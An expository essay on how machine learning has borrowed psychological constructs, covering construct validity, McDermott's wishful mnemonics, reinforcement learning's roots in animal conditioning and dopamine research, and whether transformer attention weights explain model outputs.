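# How Psychological Constructs Have Helped and Misled Machine Learning Research

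## What does it mean to borrow a construct from psychology?

Machine learning builds programs that improve at a task by adjusting to data, whereas older programs followed rules a programmer had written in advance. The field has taken much of its vocabulary from psychology. Engineers speak of networks that learn, remember, pay attention and hallucinate, and they have recently given chat programs personality questionnaires and tests that psychologists wrote for small children. In some cases researchers borrowed a developed theory or a carefully built test along with the word, but in others they borrowed little more than the word.

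When a new science has things to describe but no words for them, its researchers take terms from neighbouring fields. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, call this conceptual borrowing. Each term keeps some links to the ideas associated with it in its original field. This is often harmless. Chemists, for example, got "alcohol" from the alchemists, who took it from the Arabic name of a metallic powder used as eyeliner. Floridi and Nobre are more concerned about the case of artificial intelligence (AI), a name that the computer scientist John McCarthy recalled inventing while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. Psychology has also borrowed from computing. Ulric Neisser's 1967 book *Cognitive Psychology* compared the psychologist's task to finding out how someone has programmed a computer, and psychologists now routinely talk of encoding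 and information processing.

### Constructs and their measurement

Researchers can measure a person's height directly, but they have to infer curiosity, anxiety and intelligence from behaviour. Attributes that must be inferred in this way are called constructs. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". This definition refers to people, and a construct that psychologists developed for humans does not automatically apply to a computer program.

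To study a construct, a researcher needs an operationalisation, a concrete procedure or formula that stands in for it. Someone who studies hunger in rats, for example, might measure it by the hours since the last feeding. But Cronbach and Meehl point out that a theorist who defines hunger as a bodily need for food will not accept the two as equivalent, because that need also depends on how much energy the rat has spent.

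Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the measurement of AI systems into stages. Suppose researchers want to measure text that demeans social groups. They start with everything anyone might mean by that phrase, then narrow it to an explicit definition, such as a list of linguistic patterns like equating a group with an animal or a disease. Next they build instruments, such as annotators with written guidelines for counting the patterns, and use them to produce measurements. Splitting the stages separates disputes about whether the definition captures the idea from disputes about whether the counting follows the definition. Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers have particularly neglected the disputes about definitions.

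A measure can lack reliability or construct validity. Reliability is its consistency across repetitions, wordings and items. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. PsyPost's *What is construct validity in psychology?* gives the example of a scale that always adds five pounds to a person's weight, which makes its readings perfectly reliable but wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes random error, which reduces reliability, from systematic error, which reduces validity.

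No standard exists for checking a measure of anxiety the way a better scale can check a measurement of weight, and Cronbach and Meehl wrote their paper for that situation. They imagine a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might just as well measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Suppose it has almost no correlation with social class or career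 aims, which a measure of ambition should correlate with. Anxiety would then be a much more plausible interpretation than ambition. Psychologists call agreement with other measures of the same construct convergent validity, and weak correlation with measures of different constructs discriminant validity.

The example rests on Cronbach and Meehl's theory of meaning, in which saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the interlocking system of laws a nomological network (from the Greek *nomos*, law). Some of the laws connect constructs to one another, some connect constructs to observations, and some connect observations to each other. On this theory, a construct with no path to any observation has no place in science. Their model case is temperature, which began as what feels hot to the hand. The mercury column turned out to agree roughly with the hand and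 to behave far more regularly, and the kinetic theory of heat later explained why. Today, if hand and thermometer disagree, people trust the thermometer. Physicists even speak of the temperature of the sun and of the gas in a room as one quantity, although no single instrument measures both.

That precedent is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply a construct developed for people to machines, but physicists had a theory that covered both the sun and the room. Psychology has no comparably strong theory that covers both a child and a neural network.

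Validity also comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For example, if creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16 percent of the test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at an inventive laboratory problem, roughly 0.60² = 36 percent or more of that variation reflects creativity. The creative share then lies between 36 and 84 percent, though Cronbach and Meehl call the lower bound tentative.

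They also report a failed attempt to measure empathy. Many studies of the time had operationalised it as a judge's success in predicting how a briefly observed stranger would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis of the scoring then showed that the results depended on several habits a judge brings to perceiving anyone, so researchers could not interpret the score as skill at picking up cues from a particular person.

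### Language models and benchmarks

Many of the recently borrowed constructs are applied to large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants. Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing, then usually train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. In that writing, people often describe their feelings, opinions and guesses about each other, so a model can answer a psychological test fluently regardless of what goes on inside it.

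A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Its parts match those of a psychological test almost one for one (items, a way of marking them, test-takers, an average score). But Freiesleben (2026) observes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that psychologists have a much more mature theory of when a score justifies a conclusion about ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they got credit for a question only if they answered all four variants of it correctly on each of four runs. Kelly and colleagues call this the models' reliability, whereas in psychology reliability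 is a property of the test.

### Four kinds of borrowing

Researchers can take quite different things from psychology, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

Researchers sometimes borrow a psychological term to name a mechanism. "Attention" in a transformer, the network design behind current language models, is a calculation that assigns numerical weights to the words in a passage. If the name is only a label, it needs no evidence beyond a working calculation, but anyone who claims that the calculation resembles human attention has to show that it selects and prioritises in the ways psychologists have documented in people. Floridi and Nobre consider the similarities superficial.

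A theory can also guide a design. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began to formulate reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, "motivated by observations from psychology", according to ACM, the computing society that gave them its Turing Award. The evidence for such a design is that it performs better with the psychological principle than without it. That would not show that animals learn the same way. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a critique in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, lists mistaking artifacts for theories of cognition among AI's old habits. A claim about animals needs data from animals, and some exist in this case. The American science funder NSF credits Barto and Sutton with showing in 1981 that their method explained learning behaviour that the Rescorla–Wagner model, an existing account of conditioning, could not.

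Researchers may also borrow a construct's test and apply it to a model. In a false-belief task, the test-taker has to predict what someone with a false belief will do. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, discuss ToMnet, a small network that passed such a task in a simple grid world after training only on the behaviour of other agents. Psychologists would say that ToMnet reads behaviour and attributes no beliefs to anyone. A test-taker can pass by following a rule, roughly that agents go to the container where the reward was put while they were present to see it. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a model attributes beliefs until further experiments exclude such rules and someone shows that the test relates to its construct in machines as it does in people, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Voudouris (2025), in *Bringing Comparative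 Cognition To Computers*, warns that tests designed for humans may lead researchers to underestimate an AI system as well as overestimate it.

The most ambitious way to borrow a construct is to use it to explain a model's internal states. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they labelled "blissful". Its strength correlated 0.71 with how much the model favoured an activity. Anything that tends to accompany bliss in text could produce such a correlation, so the explanation also has to be tested by intervention. When the team artificially added the pattern, the model's preference for the activities rose. The explanation also requires evidence that "blissful" fits the pattern better than similar labels do, which is again a matter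 of discriminant validity. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not imply any subjective experience.

How people use a word can change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, an engineer might call a formula "curiosity" for convenience, a colleague might then cite the formula as a model of curiosity, and a journalist might report that a machine is curious.

### McDermott's warning

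In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers who name a part of a program after the mental ability they hope it has. He called such names wishful mnemonics (a mnemonic is a label that is easy to remember). *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his example of a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott wrote that the researcher is "merely begging the question" until he has shown that the name fits, and that he may fool many people, especially himself. McDermott suggested that the researcher instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can "convince himself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding".

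An invented example shows how the remedy works. A program answers questions about short stories. Its module UNDERSTAND finds the verb in each sentence and records who did what to whom, and a second module searches these records for answers. The program answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 10 when UNDERSTAND is switched off. The next step is to rename the module and reread the claims its author might make.

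| Claim about UNDERSTAND | The same claim about G0034 | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| UNDERSTAND turns sentences into records of actor, action and object. | G0034 turns sentences into records of actor, action and object. | All of it. Anyone can check the code. |
| UNDERSTAND raises the score from 10 to 80. | G0034 raises the score from 10 to 80. | All of it, for stories and questions of this type. |
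| The program answers correctly because it understands the story. | The program answers correctly because G0034 fills in records. | A smaller claim about records. |
| Since it understands the story, the program could explain why the characters acted as they did. | Since G0034 fills in records, the program could explain why the characters acted as they did. | Nothing. The records hold no motives. |

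When a module called UNDERSTAND is renamed G0034, it loses only the associations that readers supplied from their knowledge of people. A child who understands a story can usually retell it in other words, spot a contradiction and guess what a character will do next. Those abilities belong to the network of laws around human understanding, and a reader who sees the name UNDERSTAND tends to assume the whole network. With the name G0034, the programmer has to establish each connection by experiment, for example by rewording the stories or adding a contradiction and checking how the score changes. If the module handles rewording but fails at everything else, a more modest name than UNDERSTAND would be justified.

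Mitchell extends the warning to benchmarks. Researchers gave them names such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and after programs beat the human scores, a headline read "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Much of what Mitchell wrote in 2021 about the limits of AI is now dated, but the point about names still holds, because a program may reach a high score through statistical shortcuts in the questions without having the ability the benchmark is named after.

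McDermott's rule has a drawback, since a program made entirely of serial numbers would be close to unreadable. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025) also notes that human-sounding labels can have strict technical definitions in programs that record their own processing. In 1983 McCarthy went further and defended anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, for cases where no other wording would be as convenient. *Machine Psychology* (2023) makes a similar case for language models, arguing that psychological terms can add explanatory power even where nobody has found a direct neural counterpart for them. Jessica (2026), in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, accepts that it can be useful to reason "as if" a program had beliefs, but doubts that people can stop there, because they start crediting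 it with beliefs without noticing. Researchers have to measure how often this happens and how much the vocabulary contributes to it.

Shevlin and Halina see little danger in borrowing "memory" or "reinforcement", which have had separate technical meanings for so long that few readers will confuse them, and they think "learning" is broad enough to be acceptable. They worry about "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind", where specialists still argue over which animals qualify. "Deception" probably belongs with these. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent deceives only if it misleads another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. A false answer from a language model is therefore not enough to call it deceptive. An experimenter would also need to show that the answer misled someone and that the model kept an accurate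 representation of the facts when it gave the answer.

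## What did reinforcement learning gain from theories of animal learning?

Shevlin and Halina list "reinforcement" among the words that machine learning can borrow safely. The field took the word along with an equation that psychologists had developed to explain how animals learn to expect food or pain. Researchers could check its predictions both in animals and in programs.

### Learning from rewards

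In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in an environment. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a tic-tac-toe board, and picks an action, such as a move. It then receives a number, the reward, which might be 1 for a winning move and 0 for any other. Nobody tells the agent which move was right. It has to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, so it must sometimes try moves with unknown results and sometimes repeat moves that have worked.

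A reward often arrives long after the move that led to it. Most agents therefore also learn a value for each state, which is an estimate of the total reward still to come from there. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a tic-tac-toe player that keeps a table of its current estimates of the chance of winning from each position. A position may bring no immediate reward but still have a high value because it usually leads to a win.

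The idea of learning from consequences came from animal experiments. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food visible outside. To open one box, a cat had to press a platform, pull a string and push a bar. The cats escaped faster with repeated attempts, with times falling, for example, from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike's Law of Effect states that responses followed by satisfaction become more likely in the same situation, and responses followed by discomfort become less likely. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a similar "pleasure-pain system" for a machine.

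By the 1960s, however, most researchers had moved from trial-and-error learning to training programs on examples with known answers, although some still wrote of rewards and punishments. Sutton and Barto credit Harry Klopf with reviving trial-and-error learning in the 1970s. Klopf objected that existing programs lacked any drive to get something out of their environment. Psychology was only one of reinforcement learning's sources. Much of its mathematics came from optimal control, the engineering theory of how to steer a system while minimizing a quantity such as fuel use.

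### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

The equation came from research on classical conditioning. Ivan Pavlov had found that a dog salivates at the sound of a metronome if the sound has regularly come just before food. In 1968 Leon Kamin reported an effect called blocking, which contradicted the long-held assumption that this closeness in time was enough for learning. Suppose a rabbit has learned that a tone precedes a puff of air to the eye, so it closes its inner eyelid when it hears the tone. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone, and the puff follows as before. When the light later appears alone, the rabbit barely responds, even though a puff followed the light every time in training. Rabbits that get the tone and light together from the start do learn about the light.

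Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 by proposing that animals learn only when an outcome differs from what all the cues together predicted. Each cue has an associative strength, V, for how strongly it predicts the outcome. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = α × (R − V_total)

where α is a learning rate, R is the size of the outcome and V_total is the summed strength of the cues present. (Rescorla and Wagner split the learning rate into one factor for the cue and one for the outcome.)

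Suppose a tone starts with a strength of 0, the outcome is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The gap between the outcome and the tone's strength is 1 on the first trial, so the strength rises by half of that, to 0.5. The gap is then 0.5, so the strength rises to 0.75 on the second trial and to 0.875 on the third.

When the light is added, the two cues together predict 0.875 + 0 = 0.875, which leaves a gap of 0.125. Each cue gains half of that gap, so the tone ends up at 0.9375 and the light at 0.0625. These sum to 1, so the gap is now zero and the light gains nothing more. If both cues had started from zero, the first gap would have been 1 and the light would have reached 0.5, eight times as much.

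The gap between predicted and actual outcomes in Rescorla and Wagner's rule is often called surprise, but the rule does not require the animal to consciously expect anything. The engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had already published almost the same formula in 1960 to fit a machine's predictions to data, and Sutton and Barto pointed out the match in 1981. The animal experiments were still useful to machine learning because they produced results that the formula could not explain.

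### Prediction across time

One of those results came from Pavlov's laboratory. An assistant showed a dog a black square just before sounding a metronome that the dog had learned to associate with food, but gave no food. After ten such trials, the dog salivated at the square. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce this result, because an outcome of 0 cannot strengthen the square's association with food. The rule also treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot represent the order and timing of cues within the trial.

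Sutton and Barto solved both problems by changing what the learner predicts. Instead of the outcome of a trial, the value V at time t now stands for all the reward still to come:

Vₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward three steps away counts for 0.81 of its size. A learner that wanted to check this prediction directly would have to wait for every future reward. But everything after the first term equals γ times the value at the next step, so a correct set of predictions must satisfy, on average,

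Vₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γVₜ₊₁

The learner can therefore compare two predictions made one step apart. The amount by which they disagree is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

With γ = 0, this is Rescorla and Wagner's gap, computed at each moment instead of each trial. With the new term, γVₜ₊₁, the learner can learn from a rise in predicted reward in the same way as from a reward. Suppose a light goes off as a tone comes on, and food worth 1 follows the tone. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting (γ = 1), the values change as follows.

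| Trial | Error when the tone follows the light | New value of the light | Error when food follows the tone | New value of the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The light gains value from the tone, one trial behind it. Pavlov's black square gained strength from the metronome in the same way.

Programmers had reached part of this idea on their own. Sutton (1988) names Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as the earliest use of a temporal-difference (TD) method. The program adjusted its evaluation of each position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next, and Samuel made no reference to animal learning. In game-playing programs, TD methods ease what Marvin Minsky called the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which moves deserve credit for a win. An agent that learns from TD error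 gets feedback after every move, without waiting for the game to end.

The TD model also predicted something about animals that nobody had observed. If the added light in a blocking experiment comes on earlier than the trained tone, the jump in prediction when the tone starts is an error that increases the light's associative strength. The two cues together then predict too much, so the tone loses associative strength. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham tested this with rabbits in 1987 and found what the model predicted. According to Sutton and Barto, the three researchers noted that other models had considerable difficulty explaining the result. The confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than a fit to known data, because the modellers could not have adjusted the model to match it.

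### Dopamine neurons

The theory then turned out to match recordings from the brain. Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others, and many researchers had thought it signals reward. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the TD error with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. A monkey received a drop of juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

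The dopamine neurons' response moved from the juice to the light that predicted it, as the TD error does. If the neurons had signalled reward itself, they would have kept responding to the juice. Once the light has a value of 1, its unexpected appearance produces an error of +1, the predicted juice produces 1 − 1 = 0, and missing juice produces 0 − 1 = −1. To get the timing right, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain has a separate signal for each moment since the light appeared. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain does this.

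Recordings cannot show that the bursts cause learning, so later experimenters used light-sensitive proteins to switch dopamine neurons on at chosen moments. Sutton and Barto describe a 2013 experiment by Steinberg and colleagues in which artificial bursts made rats learn a cue that blocking would normally have kept them from learning. That fits an error signal, though Sutton and Barto add that such experiments do not show it is specifically a TD error. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* gives a reason for doubt. In its experiments, cues paired with artificial bursts did not gain value of their own, but rats linked them to whatever came next, even another cue with no value.

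Other researchers kept the prediction error but dropped the idea that every neuron computes the same one. A standard TD learner predicts only the average reward. In distributional reinforcement learning, many predictors learn side by side, each with its own learning rates for positive and negative errors. Suppose a cue brings a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. A predictor that learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones will settle around 0.75, and one with the opposite bias around 0.25. Together the predictors describe the spread of possible rewards. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* recounts evidence that dopamine neurons differ in this way. The reward size at which a neuron's response switches from negative to positive varies across neurons and correlates with how heavily each one weights positive errors.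 According to *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, the distributional method also improves the performance of artificial agents and explains the activity of single neurons in the primate cortex better than the standard method does.

### What does dopamine encode?

A more basic challenge concerns the learning rate. The worked examples set it arbitrarily to 0.5, and TD theory similarly leaves it free for simple, reliable pairings. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and the other 600. The first group needed an average of 94 trials to learn and the second only 8.8, while the dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials, respectively. Both groups therefore took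 about the same total time to learn, and the first group's extra pairings apparently did not speed up learning.

A modeller could probably reproduce these numbers by making the TD learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, but the theory gives no reason for this. Burke and colleagues prefer a model called ANCCR, in which an animal that receives a reward looks back for cues that tend to precede it. In this model, dopamine signals that an event is a likely cause of reward, and *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that the memory used for looking back lasts longer when rewards are further apart.

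Qian and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether animals learn by predicting forwards from cues or by looking back from rewards. Extra rewards between trials normally weaken an animal's response to a cue. If the animal learns by looking back, it should matter little whether a second cue signals the extra rewards, since the original cue is missing either way. They found that unsignalled rewards weakened the response more, and concluded that animals predict forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes this conclusion because animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly equivalent, so that a reward signalled by one also protects the response to the other. This objection is reasonable but needs its own test.

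Some researchers question whether dopamine's main role is in learning. On the incentive-salience view, which *Putting desire on a budget* tries to reconcile with TD learning, dopamine affects how strongly an animal acts on values it has already learned. The TD error remains useful in programs however these disputes are resolved, because there it only has to produce good predictions.

### Why this borrowing worked, and what it left out

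The borrowed theory was precise enough to be proved wrong. Psychologists, engineers and neuroscientists could all use it to calculate the same quantity, and each group had data that could count against it. The theory also passes McDermott's renaming test, because the equation still predicts blocking if we rename associative strength G0034.

Even so, associative strength is a construct that is only loosely linked to behaviour. Rescorla and Wagner assumed only that more of it produces stronger or more frequent responses. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* criticises the whole family of models because they can predict which of two animals will respond more but not by how much.

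Reinforcement learning left out much of what psychologists mean by motivation. Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats eat their fill of either food or sugar solution and then choose between them. Dopamine release fell for whichever one the rats had just consumed, and returned to its earlier pattern once they were hungry again. A programmer can imitate this by including hunger in the agent's state, but then has to decide how hunger changes the reward. Sutton and Barto find it harder to account for the fact that a hungry rat runs faster through a maze it already knows.

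An animal's basic rewards come from its evolutionary history, whereas a designer chooses the rewards for an agent. Some agents also compute an intrinsic reward, but they use a formula that a designer wrote. Sutton and Barto doubt that an animal's brain contains any single master reward signal like the R in reinforcement learning.

The word "reward" ordinarily refers to an object or event that an animal will work for, and it suggests enjoyment. In reinforcement learning it came to mean a number, and often even the number's sign is arbitrary. In a task that never ends, adding 100 to every reward turns a "punishment" of −1 into a "reward" of 99 without changing the best course of action. Animals, by contrast, have partly separate brain systems for what they seek and what they avoid.

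## How much of psychological attention is in the attention mechanism?

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted an equation that psychologists had tested on animals. The attention mechanism, a calculation central to nearly every current language model, has a much looser connection to psychology. Its inventors were working on machine translation and cited no research on human attention.

### Attention in people

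William James wrote that "everyone knows what attention is", and described it as the mind taking hold of one thing out of several it could be thinking about. Psychologists have disagreed about the details ever since, and Hommel and colleagues titled an article "No one knows what attention is". Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, finds that the many definitions share a core idea of attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources.

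Eyesight has a limit of this kind. People see fine detail with only a small area of the retina, so they move their eyes several times a second to point it at one thing after another. But people can also attend to something without looking at it. In a typical experiment, a participant stares at the centre of a screen while a cue marks a spot off to one side. A striped patch then flashes up, and the participant reports which way the stripes run. People do worse when the patch appears somewhere other than the cued spot. Their eyes have not moved, so the difference must come from what the brain does with the image.

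Attention can follow a goal or a conspicuous stimulus. A single red shape among black ones draws the eye whether or not the viewer wants to look at it. Viewers who are asked to guess a person's age from a picture scan the picture differently than they would without the task. Goals and conspicuous stimuli can also compete, so people told to look at one target sometimes look at a conspicuous distractor instead.

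### The translation model of 2014

In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) tried to improve the translation of long sentences. In earlier neural translation systems, one network (the encoder) compressed the source sentence into a single vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network (the decoder) wrote the translation from that vector. The vector was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translations got worse as sentences got longer.

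The new model kept a separate vector for every source word, each describing the word together with its surroundings. Before the decoder produces a word of the translation, a small network compares the decoder's current state with each of these vectors and gives each one a score, e, for how well it matches. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

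Finally, the model multiplies each source word's vector, h, by its weight and adds up the results:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The decoder uses this weighted average, c, to choose the next word. It then computes new scores for the word after that.

Suppose a source sentence has three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the words' vectors were just the numbers 10, 20 and 30, the decoder would receive their weighted sum, 6.65 + 4.90 + 2.70 = 14.25.

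The model learns which English words go with which French ones without labelled word pairs. A small change in a score makes a small change in the output, so training can adjust the scoring network along with the rest of the model. When the model translated "the man" as "l'homme", for example, it put weight on both English words while producing "l'". Weighting both is useful because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

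Bahdanau and colleagues compared the model with an older encoder–decoder on English-to-French translation, using the BLEU score, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human translator's.

| Longest sentences in training | BLEU without the mechanism | BLEU with the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

The new model did better after training on sentences of up to 30 words than the old one did after training on sentences of up to 50. When trained on the longer sentences, the new model also showed no decline on test sentences of 50 words or more, where the old model's scores fell sharply. In one long sentence about hospital privileges, the new model correctly translated a doctor's "status as a health care worker", which the old model turned into the doctor's "state of health".

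The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the weighting, because the new model's encoder also read the sentence in both directions. But a two-way encoder that compressed the whole sentence into one vector would presumably still do poorly on long sentences, so the weighting probably accounts for most of the improvement on them.

### Where the name came from

Bahdanau later wrote in an email that the attention mechanism was partly inspired by a classroom memory of his gaze shifting back and forth as he translated. He called the model RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" late in writing the paper.

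The paper's text is consistent with this account. The model is called "RNNsearch", and the abstract, introduction and conclusion describe it in terms of searching and aligning. The word "attention" appears only in a paragraph about the decoder, in a sentence that begins with "Intuitively". The text doesn't show who added the word or when, and it doesn't mention gaze or a classroom.

The mechanism could have been called "search," Bahdanau's own term, or "alignment," already the usual term in machine translation for matching the words of two languages. Either name would have described the calculation without suggesting much about minds.

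The attention mechanism partly resembles human attention. Its weights add up to 1, so one source word can gain weight only if others lose it, and the decoder receives a vector of fixed size however long the sentence is. Attention in the model is therefore a limited resource of sorts. The weights also change with the needs of the task, because the decoder's state depends on what it has written so far. However, people attend to some things because they cannot process everything, whereas the model must score every source word again for every word of the translation. A 20-word sentence with a 20-word translation needs 400 scores. Bahdanau and colleagues listed this extra computation as a drawback.

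### Self-attention in the transformer

In 2014 the mechanism was an addition to a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time. In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues proposed the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, removing the recurrent part and letting the words of a text exchange information directly through attention. This is called self-attention because the weights now connect positions within the same text.

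The network computes three vectors for each word, called a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of words by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, number by number, and adding up the products. The rest works as before, with softmax and a weighted average, this time of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the number of dimensions in each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. In "the bank of the river", the query for "bank" might match the key for "river" well. The value for "river" would then get a large weight, and the vector for "bank" would move towards the meaning of a riverside.

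This change made training faster, because the network can process all the words of a training text at once, but it also made the weights much harder to interpret. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. A small model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 sets of weights for every word, so the model as a whole has no single focus of attention. After the first layer, the vector at "bank" already contains information from other words, so a weight on that position is no longer just a weight on the word "bank".

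The queries also come from the same text as the keys, and no separate goal directs them. However, a user can put an instruction in the text, and the weights on later words can then depend on that instruction.

### Do the weights explain a prediction?

Researchers soon began to colour the words of a text by their attention weights and present the result as an explanation of the model's output. If a model classified a film review as negative and "waste" had the darkest colour, they would take "waste" to be the reason.

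In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's output, using recurrent networks that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence followed from another. They reasoned that if the weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

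The first test compared attention with how sensitive the output was to a small change in each word (its gradient) and with how much the output changed when the word was deleted. Psychologists would call this a check of convergent validity. The agreement was modest. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged about 0.44 for film reviews, and for messages about hockey or baseball it was 0.07 for one sport and 0.21 for the other.

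For the second test, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled a trained model's attention weights, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the model's output by no more than 0.01. They often succeeded. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste". They found other weights that were highest on "was", and the output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. One exception was a model that inferred from hospital notes whether a patient had diabetes. When it had predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such notes are decisive.

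Such different weights can produce nearly the same output when the words have similar vectors. Suppose two words' vectors are, for simplicity, the single numbers 4.0 and 4.1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 4.01, and swapping the weights changes it only to 4.09. Colouring the text by weight would show attention jumping from one word to the other, but the rest of the network would receive almost the same number. If the second number were −4.0, the swap would change the average from 3.2 to −3.2.

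Recurrent encoders tend to make the vectors of different words more alike, because each vector also carries information about the surrounding text. The vector at "was" may contain a good deal of information about the reviewer's disappointment. Jain and Wallace's data fit this interpretation. When they used a simpler encoder that handled each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to almost 0.7 for the film reviews and more than 0.7 for the hockey and baseball messages.

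The size of the vectors matters as well, because a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing even with a weight of 0.9. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a method by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for this.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first test but objected to the second, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights one text at a time, after training, without showing that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be informative without being the only one possible. A film review in the data has 179 words on average, and the model reduces all of their vectors to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same number.

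"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) first tests whether the models need attention at all. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) barely fell for sorting news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960. When the weights matter this little, being able to rearrange them without changing the model's predictions shows little about attention. Diabetes is a better test case because the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the models from eight random starting points and found that, for patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot even with no deliberate attempt to change them.

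Next they trained complete "adversary" networks to match the originals' predictions with different attention weights, with partial success. For film reviews, one adversary was as accurate as the original (0.906 against 0.902) and had clearly different attention weights, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by working on each text separately.

In their last and most original test, they took the attention weights from each network and gave them to a much simpler network that processed each word in isolation. If the weights mark the words that matter, they should help the simple network too.

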